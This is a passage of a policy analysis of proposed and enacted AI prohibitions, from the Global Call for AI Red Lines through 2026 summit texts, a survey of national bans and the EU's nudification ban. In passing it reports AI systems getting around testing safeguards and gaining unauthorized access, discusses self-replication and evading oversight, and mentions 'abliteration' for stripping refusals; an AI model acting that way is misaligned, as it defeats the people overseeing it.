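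At its launch in September 2025, the FAQ had eight examples, four under each heading. By the end of July 2026, it had ten. Seven of the original eight have kept their wording, so the campaign has not, for instance, turned a ban on deployment into a ban on development. The self-replication item already covered both development and deployment at launch, although Computerworld's *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance* quoted it only from the word "deployment" onwards.

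The two examples added in the revision, children's safety and superhuman persuasion, are the only ones on the list that combine different kinds of prohibition. Each of the eight examples at launch was of a single kind, even when its label was wrong: three prohibited uses, two prohibited behaviors and three prohibited capabilities. The additions match two of the six areas of risk that the campaign reports hearing about at all its workshops, children's safety and mass manipulation. The campaign was probably filling gaps in the hazards it covered and paying less attention to the form of the bans.

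The other change was to the cyber example. Computerworld quoted the launch version, which consisted only of the sentence about releasing agents. The 2026 version adds that the ban covers "at minimum" three things:

- mass social engineering, meaning attacks that trick many people into giving up passwords, if novices can carry them out with AI's help;
- autonomous attacks on well-defended critical infrastructure, from the first reconnaissance to the final damage;
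- finding and exploiting unknown software flaws consistently faster than defenders can repair them.

The autonomous attacks are a more precise version of the original hazard. The password attacks broaden the item considerably, because they need a human attacker and don't have to disrupt any infrastructure. They also depend on uplift, meaning how much the AI helps the attacker. Whether an AI can exploit flaws faster than defenders can repair them depends partly on the defenders, as does the damage condition in the Beijing item.

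The new text doesn't make clear whether these are abilities or attacks. If they are abilities, they specify which agents nobody may release without controls, but if they are attacks, part of the item now bans conduct. The opening sentence is about release, which suggests they are abilities, and the item still seems best described as a capability prohibition, though it was easier to classify in 2025.

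Newer lists are arranged differently. In February 2026, The Future Society, the campaign's co-organizer, grouped the London experts' red lines by hazard, under seven headings such as loss of control, cyber-offense and human rights. These headings don't classify the bans as limits on capabilities, behaviors or uses, so they can't mislabel them in that way, but the bans themselves are no more uniform.

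A much shorter list came from technology workers. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to remove restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War, and more than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then urged their companies to uphold the same limits. Both limits apply to uses, which is natural for contract terms because they bind a customer.

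### The Universal Guidelines and the termination principle

The Global Call's termination example turns a duty on operators into a prohibition on developers. The example comes from The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a list of twelve principles that a civil-society coalition presented in Brussels. The final text, which Think Digital Partners (2018) reprinted, requires an institution that has established an AI system to terminate it "if human control of the system is no longer possible". The Global Call instead forbids developers to build a system that nobody could terminate in that situation.

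A good argument for this change is that an institution may be unable to shut down a system that has escaped all human control, and so can't fulfill a duty to do so. The Public Voice explains in a memorandum that the obligation presumes that systems must remain within human control, but that presumption doesn't help an operator whose system no longer responds. A rule on design would deal with the problem in advance.

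The campaign's organizers probably knew they had changed the rule, because another answer in the FAQ correctly describes the 2018 principle as an obligation to shut systems down. But they replaced that duty, whereas a layered list would include both rules. An operator who loses control of a system but delays cutting its power because the system is profitable violates the Universal Guidelines, or at least their purpose, but not the Global Call's example.

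The trigger had changed once before. A draft that the Michael Dukakis Institute posted before the Brussels event required an institution to terminate a system "if it will lose control of the system". The draft would have required action earlier, based on a prediction. The final version is easier to apply because it requires termination only once control has become impossible, but by then termination may be impossible too.

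Both of the Guidelines' outright prohibitions are on uses. No institution may establish or maintain a secret profiling system, and no national government may establish or maintain a general-purpose score on its citizens or residents. The draft would have banned any national score, but the final text does not ban scores with a narrow purpose, such as detecting tax fraud. According to the memorandum, the scoring ban applies only to governments because competition and regulation might restrain private scores, while nothing would counterbalance a government's.

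Each of these prohibitions specifies who must obey it, and an investigator could establish a breach from an institution's records without testing a model. That makes them much easier to enforce than an item that begins "No AI system should".

People close to the Guidelines have nevertheless described red lines in terms of systems. In *The AI Red Line Challenge*, Randolph and Rotenberg (2024) call the Guidelines one of their earlier initiatives and keep the two prohibitions separate from the termination obligation. But they generally describe red lines as determining which AI systems nobody should develop or deploy, and compare them to product bans such as the 1988 US ban on lawn darts. A product ban applies whatever the owner intends, whereas many of the AI prohibitions they list depend on purpose or setting, such as the EU's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Thinking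 in terms of product safety may be one reason campaigners write about "systems that" do something even when they object to a use. Rotenberg later signed the Global Call.

### The superintelligence statement

According to Wikipedia's *Superintelligence ban*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it can happen safely and controllably. This is close to a pure capability prohibition, because it applies regardless of what such a system would do or what anyone would use it for. It is also unusually broad, because it covers general ability rather than a specific skill such as hacking.

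It is less clear when somebody would break this rule. "Developing superintelligence" could mean finishing a system that meets the definition, in which case a company could keep making its models more capable and comply until the last step. It could also mean working towards such a system, in which case a company that had declared superintelligence its goal would be in breach long before it succeeded. This second reading makes compliance depend on what the developer is trying to build, even though the rule appears to be about machines. It would also be more useful for prevention, since a violation that occurs only once superintelligence exists might come too late to correct.

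The ban allows no exceptions while it lasts, but the conditions for lifting it make it a moratorium. It is still stricter than a typical company threshold because the statement would make resuming work depend on scientists and the public, rather than on a company's own judgment that its safeguards are good enough.

British lawmakers have since proposed a ban that covers more stages of a system's life. By September 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, their proposals included a duty on the UK government to seek a global ban on the "development, deployment and operation" of superintelligent AI. Including deployment and operation would extend the ban to a company that acquired a system from someone who had built it illegally. The same capability would trigger the ban at each stage.

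### What the mislabeling proves

Because the labels are wrong, nobody should plan enforcement from the headings. A government that responded to the heading "behaviors" by monitoring AI agents in operation would find that three of the four examples call mainly for tests before release.

The campaign took several of its examples from other texts, including the Beijing statement and UNESCO's recommendation, and then had to sort them under two headings. An item can end up under the wrong heading simply because it kept its original wording, so misplaced items are weaker evidence that the organizers don't understand the distinction. The OECD post inviting readers to join the campaign draws the distinction well. It lists surveillance under both headings, with one rule against deploying AI for surveillance and another on how developers design systems.

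Even that post is inconsistent. It defines behavioral red lines as actions that AI must never take, but its first example requires that systems be "unable to" conduct public surveillance. It also describes self-replication as an identifiable action, while the FAQ published for the same launch prohibits the capability. ControlAI, another campaign group, makes the opposite mistake. Its policy brief proposes a ban on "dangerous AI capabilities" but lists unauthorized replication, which is a behavior. These mistakes suggest that writers in this field often treat "capability" and "behavior" as interchangeable when they want a system to be safe by design.

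The organizers can fairly reply that an FAQ is not a legal draft, especially when it endorses none of its examples. In an online exchange in autumn 2025, Segerie called the exact wording "pretty finicky" and wrote that even the core team was too unsure of it to include specific red lines in the letter. He also conceded that red lines on AI behavior have a problematic gray area, but argued that an arbitrary threshold can still be useful, as in aviation and nuclear power.

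When the same critic pressed him to be more precise, Segerie proposed a ban on deploying any system that an expert panel judged to have a non-trivial probability of killing everyone, along with two of OpenAI's capability thresholds. One threshold concerns AI that can automate AI research, and one of its two tests is whether a model can produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. All of his proposals were based on estimated risk or capability, not conduct. This is some evidence that "behaviors" loosely meant dangers that come from AI systems themselves, while "uses" meant dangers that come from people.

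This reading would explain the headings over self-replication and the termination principle, and perhaps over impersonation, if the organizers had fraudsters in mind. It doesn't fit weapons of mass destruction, where the danger normally involves a person who wants the weapon, and it doesn't fit "Cyber malicious use" at all. When the campaign revised that item, it added password attacks by novices, who are plainly people misusing AI, but kept the item under behaviors.

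## What governments have committed to internationally

Governments have agreed to much less than the campaigners ask for, but their commitments are easier to classify. The few practices they have ruled out are uses of AI. Their commitments on capabilities concern thresholds, tests and incident reports instead of bans.

### Social scoring, surveillance and nuclear weapons

The commitment with the widest support is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, from November 2021. UNESCO's members agreed that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". This prohibits a use, so a company does not violate it just by building software that could score a whole population.

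The recommendation is not legally binding, and the members didn't define either practice precisely, so a government with cameras on every street can describe them as ordinary policing. The members also wrote that, "as a rule", life-and-death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems. That qualifier allows exceptions, which a red line would not. The United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time.

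The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, doesn't ban any specific practice. Article 16 requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures on "certain uses" of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. One government could ban emotion recognition software in schools while another considers banning the same software and decides against it, and both would comply with the article.

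The convention's clause on bans does not cover building AI systems. The convention also excludes national defense entirely and exempts most research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. It therefore offers little support to a party that wants to stop a company from training a dangerous model.

The third commitment is narrower. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They worded this as something to preserve, but it is in effect a use prohibition, because it means neither state should hand that decision to a machine. It is a political statement, without ratification or inspections.

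The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Software could detect incoming missiles, rank targets and recommend a launch to a president with a few minutes to decide, and this would seem to comply as long as the president made the decision. The Global Call's example also covers "critical command decisions". Even so, the Lima statement is the clearest red line on AI that the United States and China have both accepted.

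### The Seoul thresholds

Capabilities feature much more in two texts from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The British and South Korean governments announced the first, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which is a set of voluntary promises by companies. Sixteen companies made them at the summit and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. By December 2025, twelve companies had published the safety policies that the commitments call for.

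Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". The company chooses its own thresholds and can base them on capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people will use the model. If a model reaches a threshold, development or deployment is to continue only if the company judges that the risk remaining after mitigation is below that threshold. If no mitigation can achieve this, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model.

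Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. It tests a new model without safeguards and finds that the model can do this. It then trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter that blocks harmful answers, and tests again. Almost every attempt now fails, so the company judges the remaining risk tolerable and releases the model. The company has kept its promise, but it would probably be in breach of a prohibition on the capability itself, because the knowledge is still in the model and the safeguards only make it harder to reach.

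The difference between prohibiting a capability and mitigating its risk matters most when safeguards fail. If someone steals a model or its developer publishes it for download, others may be able to remove its safeguards. AI developers acknowledged this problem in a declaration they signed with several governments in Paris in November 2026, which mentions "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's trained tendency to refuse. A mitigation that others can undo lowers the risk only while the developer keeps control of the model, whereas a capability prohibition doesn't depend on that control.

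A prohibition differs from the Seoul commitments in who decides whether mitigation is adequate, and when. Under the commitments, the company itself decides, often after it has paid to train the model, and it can usually think of another safeguard to try. A government that bans the model decides beforehand, for every company. It is still reasonable to object that this is only a difference of degree, since a prohibition could be seen as a threshold for which the drafters have decided in advance that no mitigation will ever be adequate. The "in the extreme" clause of the Seoul commitments, which rules out development when mitigation fails, is the nearest that any of these international texts comes to a capability prohibition.

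Ministers from 27 countries, including the United States but not China, issued the second Seoul text with the European Union. The ministers named two groups of capabilities that could pose severe risks. The first is the ability to meaningfully help non-state actors obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. The second is the "capability or propensity" to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating without permission.

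These are close to the hazards on the scientists' Beijing list, which was then two months old. The scientists wrote that no system should have these abilities or take these actions, but the ministers wrote only that severe risks could follow. In their plan of action, quoted in CFG's *AI risk thresholds*, a set of policy recommendations for the next summit, the ministers saw a role for governments in identifying thresholds at which risks "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". They therefore allowed for mitigation, as the companies did, and left the thresholds to be identified later.

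### What governments agreed to in 2026

Governments still had not agreed on those thresholds in 2026, though they discussed AI risk far more than before. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that at the June summit in Evian, France, G7 leaders agreed to share data and to work towards impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. They also asked finance and cybersecurity officials to study the effects of the most advanced models, but none of these measures prohibits any AI capability, behavior or use.

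In September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission were the first to sign the Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked for mandatory testing before deployment, shared reporting of serious incidents, and talks on a new international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Crossing a threshold would therefore lead to a meeting, where states might agree on a ban, extra safeguards or nothing.

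The leaders were worried about behavior, because AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems, but they chose capability as the trigger for a meeting. This could be sensible, since capability tests can give a warning before an incident occurs. However, a system of modest ability that broke into a government database would not trigger a meeting unless the states defined the thresholds to include such cases.

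The UN General Assembly opened its annual debate the next day. Delegations mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements, whereas only five delegations had done so four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Donald Trump said that the US "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and would encourage the technology, "not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A day later, at the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned against letting international dialogue drift towards "global governance".

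China is much more willing to discuss international rules, but its public position is general and includes no test for deciding which systems no one may build. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supports talks within the UN on an international institution for AI and calls for AI to always remain under human control. It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. If states adopted these two objections as rules, they would be prohibitions on uses. Xi repeated the call for human control when he visited Washington in September 2026, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

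Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that this is Trump's preferred name for AI, not a reference to superintelligence, and the Chinese text describes an AI dialogue. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The incident channel could help with monitoring, but the two governments would still need to agree on what counts as a breach.

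The most detailed text of the autumn came from a meeting French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on November 9. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, including France, the United Kingdom, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, independent assessment and early warnings about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French Center for AI Safety, which helps run the Global Call, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

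One promise in the declaration resembles the campaign's termination principle. Developers committed to having mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. The campaign's example would forbid building a system that nobody could shut down after losing control of it. The Paris promise does not cover this case, because a system that has copied itself to someone else's servers is no longer within the developer's control. The promise also requires only that developers have shutdown mechanisms, so a developer could fulfill it and still build a system that might escape.

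Macron was more willing to speak of bans when the subject was children. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) reports that he called for a ban on AI that presents a risk to them. If he meant AI products, the ban would apply to systems as well as to the people who misuse them. However, one president's appeal is not a commitment by governments, and the wording is too vague to classify.

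### The campaign's deadline

The Global Call asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. By early December they had not, and they will almost certainly miss the deadline. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on November 23, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Even if they meet his timetable, they may finish almost a year after the campaign's deadline, and a framework for managing risks need not contain any prohibitions.

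The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July. In November, Guterres was still calling on countries to agree on common baselines for advanced AI and common methods for verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The dialogue's mandate covers only non-military AI, so states would have to discuss nuclear command and autonomous weapons elsewhere.

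The closest thing to a shared red line in 2026 was the idea that AI must remain under human control. The 22 leaders wrote it into their call, Xi said it in Washington, and Xinhua reports that participants in Barbados wanted an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. In the Lima statement, the phrase had a definite meaning because it referred to a single decision. Applied to AI in general, it could mean a ban on building systems that people cannot control, on systems evading control, or on operators handing over too much control. It could also refer to an outcome, the loss of control itself. The phrase is a good candidate for constructive ambiguity, since governments that disagree about what it prohibits can still endorse it.

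### Do governments prefer to prohibit uses?

The table shows the main international texts by kind and legal force.

| Text | What the parties accepted | Kind | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | No social scoring or mass surveillance | Use prohibition | Not binding |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | No development or deployment if mitigation cannot keep risks below the company's own thresholds | Threshold with a conditional prohibition | Voluntary |
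| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Work on identifying thresholds | Threshold | Not binding |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | A duty to consider bans on certain uses | No prohibition | Binding on parties once in force |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Use prohibition | Political statement |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 2026 | Support for exploring an institution that convenes states at capability thresholds | Threshold | Political statement |
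| Paris Declaration, 2026 | Evaluation, shutdown mechanisms and incident reporting | No prohibition | Political statement |

Governments have accepted prohibitions on three uses of AI (social scoring, mass surveillance and nuclear launch decisions) but no unconditional limit on what anyone may build. This is what we would expect if they find use prohibitions easier to accept, but three is a small sample, and the 2026 texts add no new use prohibitions. All three prohibitions are also in texts without legal force, so governments gave up little by agreeing to them.

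How much governments and companies would lose from a prohibition may explain the pattern better than whether it covers a capability, a behavior or a use. A ban on social scoring takes little business away from companies that train the most advanced models, and nuclear powers have their own reasons to keep humans in charge of their arsenals. A ban on models above some level of ability would directly restrict the leading developers, most of which are in the United States and China.

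A ban on letting autonomous weapons make the decision to kill would prohibit a use, but it would also place a heavy burden on militaries that want such weapons. If governments simply preferred to prohibit uses, they should have agreed to this ban easily. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials were still asking states to begin negotiating a binding instrument, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Guterres repeated the request in late November. The delay fits the explanation that governments resist prohibitions that would burden them.

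Older treaties also suggest that states can accept limits on what may be made once they decide they can do without it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The United States had already given up its program, partly because it saw little military value in the weapons. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the treaty allows the same germs and toxins for peaceful purposes, so intent still matters.

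Protecting domestic developers can't be the whole explanation, though, because many of the 20 countries behind the September call have no leading AI company, and their leaders still did not ask for a ban on building anything. They may worry about being left behind. A worldwide limit on capabilities could preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when it starts, and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the November summit that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. The G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced US models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Governments that are asking for access to the most capable models have a reason not to campaign to ban them.

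Governments may also object to outside control more than to limits on building. On June 12, 2026, three days before the Evian summit, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models on national security grounds. Bitter reports that the company shut them down worldwide. The US government is evidently willing to stop a model when it makes the decision itself, but three months later it told the UN that it would not accept a global scheme.

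Some of the companies that would bear the cost have asked for more international control. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that OpenAI wants an organization that could enable coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". This is consistent with the explanation based on cost, because a limit that binds every competitor costs a company less than one it adopts alone. But it suggests that opposition from developers is not the only obstacle.

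Capability prohibitions are also harder to verify than bans on uses that leave official records. To judge whether a model can make a novice dangerous, states would need tests they all trust and access to models that companies and armed forces keep secret. The G7, the Paris signatories and Guterres all put common evaluation methods near the top of their lists, so governments may be working on the tests before they decide what to ban. If so, capability prohibitions should become more acceptable as the tests improve. But if the main obstacle is what states would have to give up, better tests will change little, because the United States and China would still have the most to lose.

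## What the law already prohibits and how often it targets uses

National rules are better evidence of what governments will forbid than summit declarations are, because the people drafting national rules usually have to decide who must obey them. In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues published what appears to be the first provision-by-provision survey of such rules outside the United States and China. They found 127 prohibitions in 20 jurisdictions, of which 90 address a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome.

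### How the researchers counted

The sample covers what the researchers call AI middle powers, places that host no developer of the most advanced models but have a large enough market or enough regional influence to affect how people use them. The researchers excluded any place where a locally headquartered company had trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53. France and Canada qualified because their leading developers, Mistral and Cohere, fell below it. The sample includes the European Union and nineteen others, among them the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and Peru. The researchers chose them partly for regional spread and for the languages the researchers could read, so the sample is not random, and they warn against generalizing from it.

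Five researchers searched official texts in June and July 2026 and found 101 documents that met their criteria. They included guidelines, national strategies and unpassed bills as well as laws, provided that the text defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or responded to risks specific to it. They included technology-neutral laws only if these targeted a harm such as voice cloning and expressly covered AI-generated material. The count therefore leaves out ordinary laws against hacking, although they apply to criminals who hack with AI.

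The researchers normally made one record for each section of a document. They classified each prohibition by whether it targets a capability, a use or an outcome. They also recorded whether it is absolute or conditional, whether it is binding, and whether it specifies a way to detect breaches.

This scheme separates laws that would fall into the same category under the Global Call's division into behaviors and uses. For example, one law might forbid companies to release a model that can design a pathogen, and another might forbid them to make fake election videos with any model. Both laws regulate what companies do, but only the first requires someone to test the model.

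### What they found

| Kind | Number | Share of the total | Binding | Names a way to detect breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use prohibition | 90 | 71% | About half | About half |
| Capability prohibition | 24 | 19% | A fifth | Two fifths |
| Outcome prohibition | 13 | 10% | No figure | No figure |

The gap between prohibitions on uses and prohibitions on capabilities is much wider in binding law. The shares that Schwab and colleagues report imply about 45 binding prohibitions on uses and only about five on capabilities. The United Arab Emirates, Australia and India account for 19 of the 24 capability prohibitions, and they mostly write what developers or agencies "should" do, so a company could ignore most of these provisions without breaking the law.

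Of the 127 prohibitions, 56 percent specify no way to detect a breach. Among those that specify one, more than half rely on the regulated company or agency to monitor itself, and only about one in seven identifies an outside monitor, such as the police or a certification body.

The detection problem is worst for absolute bans, the prohibitions that most resemble red lines. Only 39 of the 127 prohibitions are absolute, and 27 of those name no detection mechanism. The researchers explain that absolute bans tend to appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which depend on complaints, ordinary policing or damage to reputation. Conditional bans more often belong to regulatory systems that already have inspectors. If so, removing the exceptions from a ban doesn't necessarily make it more effective.

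The prohibitions also cover different subjects from those on the scientists' lists. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capability.

### One risk in four wordings

Loss of control shows how differently governments can approach one risk. Schwab and colleagues found it in four forms:

- Emirati ethics documents rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives humans.
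- The assessment framework of New South Wales, an Australian state, calls for limits on self-replication and a switch that can stop a system in real time.
- India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions that a system would otherwise take by itself.
- The EU's code of practice, which helps developers meet their separate duties for general-purpose models, obliges them not to proceed in certain circumstances.

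The Emirati, New South Wales, Indian and EU texts all use different thresholds and triggers. For example, an agent that can copy itself to new servers but has never done so seems to comply with the Emirati wording, because it hasn't hurt or deceived anyone. It could fail the New South Wales assessment if nothing limits its copying. An Indian company could run it as long as a person approved its critical actions. Under the EU code, whether it complied would depend on the developer's own risk process.

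The type of document probably helps explain why the four texts differ. An ethics charter states what AI must never do, an assessment framework gives officials something to check, and a code for developers regulates development. A bargain between signatories cannot explain the differences, because nobody negotiated the four texts together. An international list that borrowed from all four would contain several kinds of prohibition even if its drafters had no plan and no disagreements.

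### How far to trust the count

The main reason for caution is that these governments don't host the leading developers. Schwab and colleagues point out that the governments must regulate models built elsewhere, by companies they can't license or tax. They may regulate uses because they have jurisdiction over the users. The United States and China could regulate development directly, so a count of their laws might give a different result.

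The researchers also left out defense and national security, where many rules are secret, and voluntary company policies, which rely heavily on capability thresholds. They might therefore have missed limits on capabilities. They certainly missed many prohibitions on uses, because they also left out most technology-neutral criminal law, which is almost entirely about conduct.

The totals also measure how many sections lawmakers wrote, not how much those sections restrict. A single ban on releasing dangerous models could matter more than ten narrow bans on particular uses.

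The study is a working paper. A language model proposed the coding for 471 of its 587 records, including 98 from translated texts. A researcher checked every record against its source, which should have caught most errors. But the provision-level records are available only on request, so outsiders can't easily repeat the classification.

The scheme has no class for behavior. The Emirati rule against AI that autonomously hurts people would be a behavior prohibition under the definitions used here, but the researchers had to classify it as a capability, a use or an outcome. Ten of the 24 capability prohibitions come from the Emirates, so some of those may be bans on what systems do, and the number of true capability prohibitions could be even smaller. The finding that prohibitions mainly target uses is fairly safe, because reclassifying all 24 would still leave 90 use prohibitions.

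### How Article 5 reaches both sellers and users

The largest group of binding prohibitions in the sample comes from Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. Its first bans began to apply in February 2025, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Most of them forbid placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it for a listed practice.

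Placing a system on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time. Putting it into service means supplying it to a customer for first use, or starting to use one's own system. These two acts normally concern the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. The third act, use, concerns the deployer, the organization that uses the system. If a company sells software for reading factory workers' emotions and a factory installs it, both can be in breach, whereas a ban on use alone would apply only to the factory.

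When Article 5 prohibits selling software, the reason is usually the practice the software is for. The article can look like a set of capability prohibitions because a seller may breach it before anyone has used the software. But a camera system that counts customers does not become illegal merely because an engineer could adapt it to read emotions.

The items also differ in what they prohibit. The ban on live facial recognition by police in public places covers only use, so it does not stop companies from selling the technology. Police may still use it in exceptional cases, such as a search for a missing person. The ban on manipulative systems combines purpose, behavior and outcome, because it covers systems whose objective or effect is to distort people's decisions, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely.

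Exceptions like the one for police are common. Schwab and colleagues classify 90 percent of the EU's prohibitions as conditional. Few of the bans in Article 5 apply in all circumstances, although campaigners often cite it as a precedent for red lines.

### The Grok affair

The newest items in Article 5 ban "nudification" systems, which generate sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. These bans have applied since December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

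The ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that users had been able to generate thousands of nude images of people, including minors. In January 2026, 57 members of the European Parliament urged the European Commission to confirm that the AI Act already banned such tools, according to Sumsub's *EU Lawmakers Call to Confirm Ban on AI Nudifying Apps* (2026). The Commission was soon considering a new ban, Werner reported in *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026).

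The Commission's annual review of the prohibitions later identified a potential gap, because Article 5 did not cover these systems. A Portuguese government notice, *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*, summarizes that finding. Any list of forbidden practices has the same weakness, because it can be precise about the harms its drafters anticipated, but somebody has to amend it when a new one appears.

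Lawmakers could act quickly because the Commission had already proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025. On March 18, two parliamentary committees added a ban by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Eunews. By April, negotiators for Parliament and the member states had agreed to word the ban narrowly so that it would not cover harmless systems, according to the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached a deal in May.

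Grok clearly influenced the decision to legislate, but its influence on the wording has to be inferred. A ban limited to apps built for undressing people would probably have missed Grok, which is a general chatbot, but the final text also covers general systems that lack adequate safeguards. JURIST reports that an update to Grok's image-editing tools had created a loophole, which strengthened the case for monitoring safeguards continuously. Under the law, providers should now correct misuse that they observe or that others report. Regulators also investigated Grok, but the recitals that explain the ban mention neither the chatbot nor any investigation. The investigations may have kept up the pressure on lawmakers without affecting the text.

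Markéta Gregorová, one of Parliament's negotiators, told Tech Policy Press that most providers already had protective measures and would face minimal costs from the ban (*EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*). This fits the pattern in international commitments, where governments have been most willing to prohibit what leading developers can easily give up.

### Purpose, capability or missing safeguards?

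The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies its ban differently to providers and deployers. A deployer violates the ban only by using a system for the purpose of generating or manipulating the forbidden material. A provider violates it by supplying a system intended for that purpose, or by supplying one whose design, training or capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and correct misuse.

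The table applies these rules to sexual images of identifiable adults who have not consented.

| Situation | Breach? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells an app for undressing people in photographs. | Yes, by the company | Purpose |
| A company releases a general image generator that readily makes such pictures and has no safeguards. | Yes, by the company | Foreseeable output and missing safeguards |
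| The generator has adequate safeguards, and the company promptly corrects any misuse it learns of. | No | Adequate safeguards |
| A film studio gets around those safeguards to make such a picture of an actor. | Yes, by the studio | Purpose |
| An advertising agency uses the unprotected generator for landscapes and gets such a picture by accident. | Not by the agency | No forbidden purpose |

The ban is therefore a hybrid. It resembles a capability prohibition in the second case, where the company is in breach as soon as it releases the generator, even if nobody has made an illegal picture yet. But the drafters state in a recital that the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical ability to generate images, and the same ability is legal in the third case. The ban prohibits providers from releasing a generator without protection.

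The safeguards could include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The article requires them to "reliably prevent" the forbidden result. The recital is more lenient and requires only that the measures match the state of the art and sufficiently reduce its likelihood. On that reading, a provider could comply even if its system occasionally produced an illegal picture. It could also stop complying without changing anything if its competitors developed much better filters.

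This part of the ban works much like the companies' Seoul commitments, which allow a dangerous ability if safeguards reduce the risk enough. But here the company doesn't have the final say, because regulators can disagree with its judgment and fine it up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

In the European Parliament press release *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, called the result an "outright ban" on nudification apps. That is a fair description for apps designed to undress people without their consent, but not for general image generators. Even a purpose-built app can be legal if the person pictured has explicitly consented and the provider has a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. The model may produce the same picture with or without consent,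 so testing the model alone cannot always establish a breach.

The rules on child sexual abuse material have no exception for consent, but they allow authorities to generate it for criminal investigations where national law permits. They also allow evaluators to generate it when testing whether a system complies, because the test itself might otherwise break the rules.

### What the ban leaves to others

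The ban on use has a large gap, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The ban therefore probably doesn't cover a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate, which leaves the teenager to national criminal law, although the company that supplied the tool may be in breach. According to the European Union's recitals, the ban and national criminal law are expected to overlap in other cases, and member states must not punish the same conduct twice.

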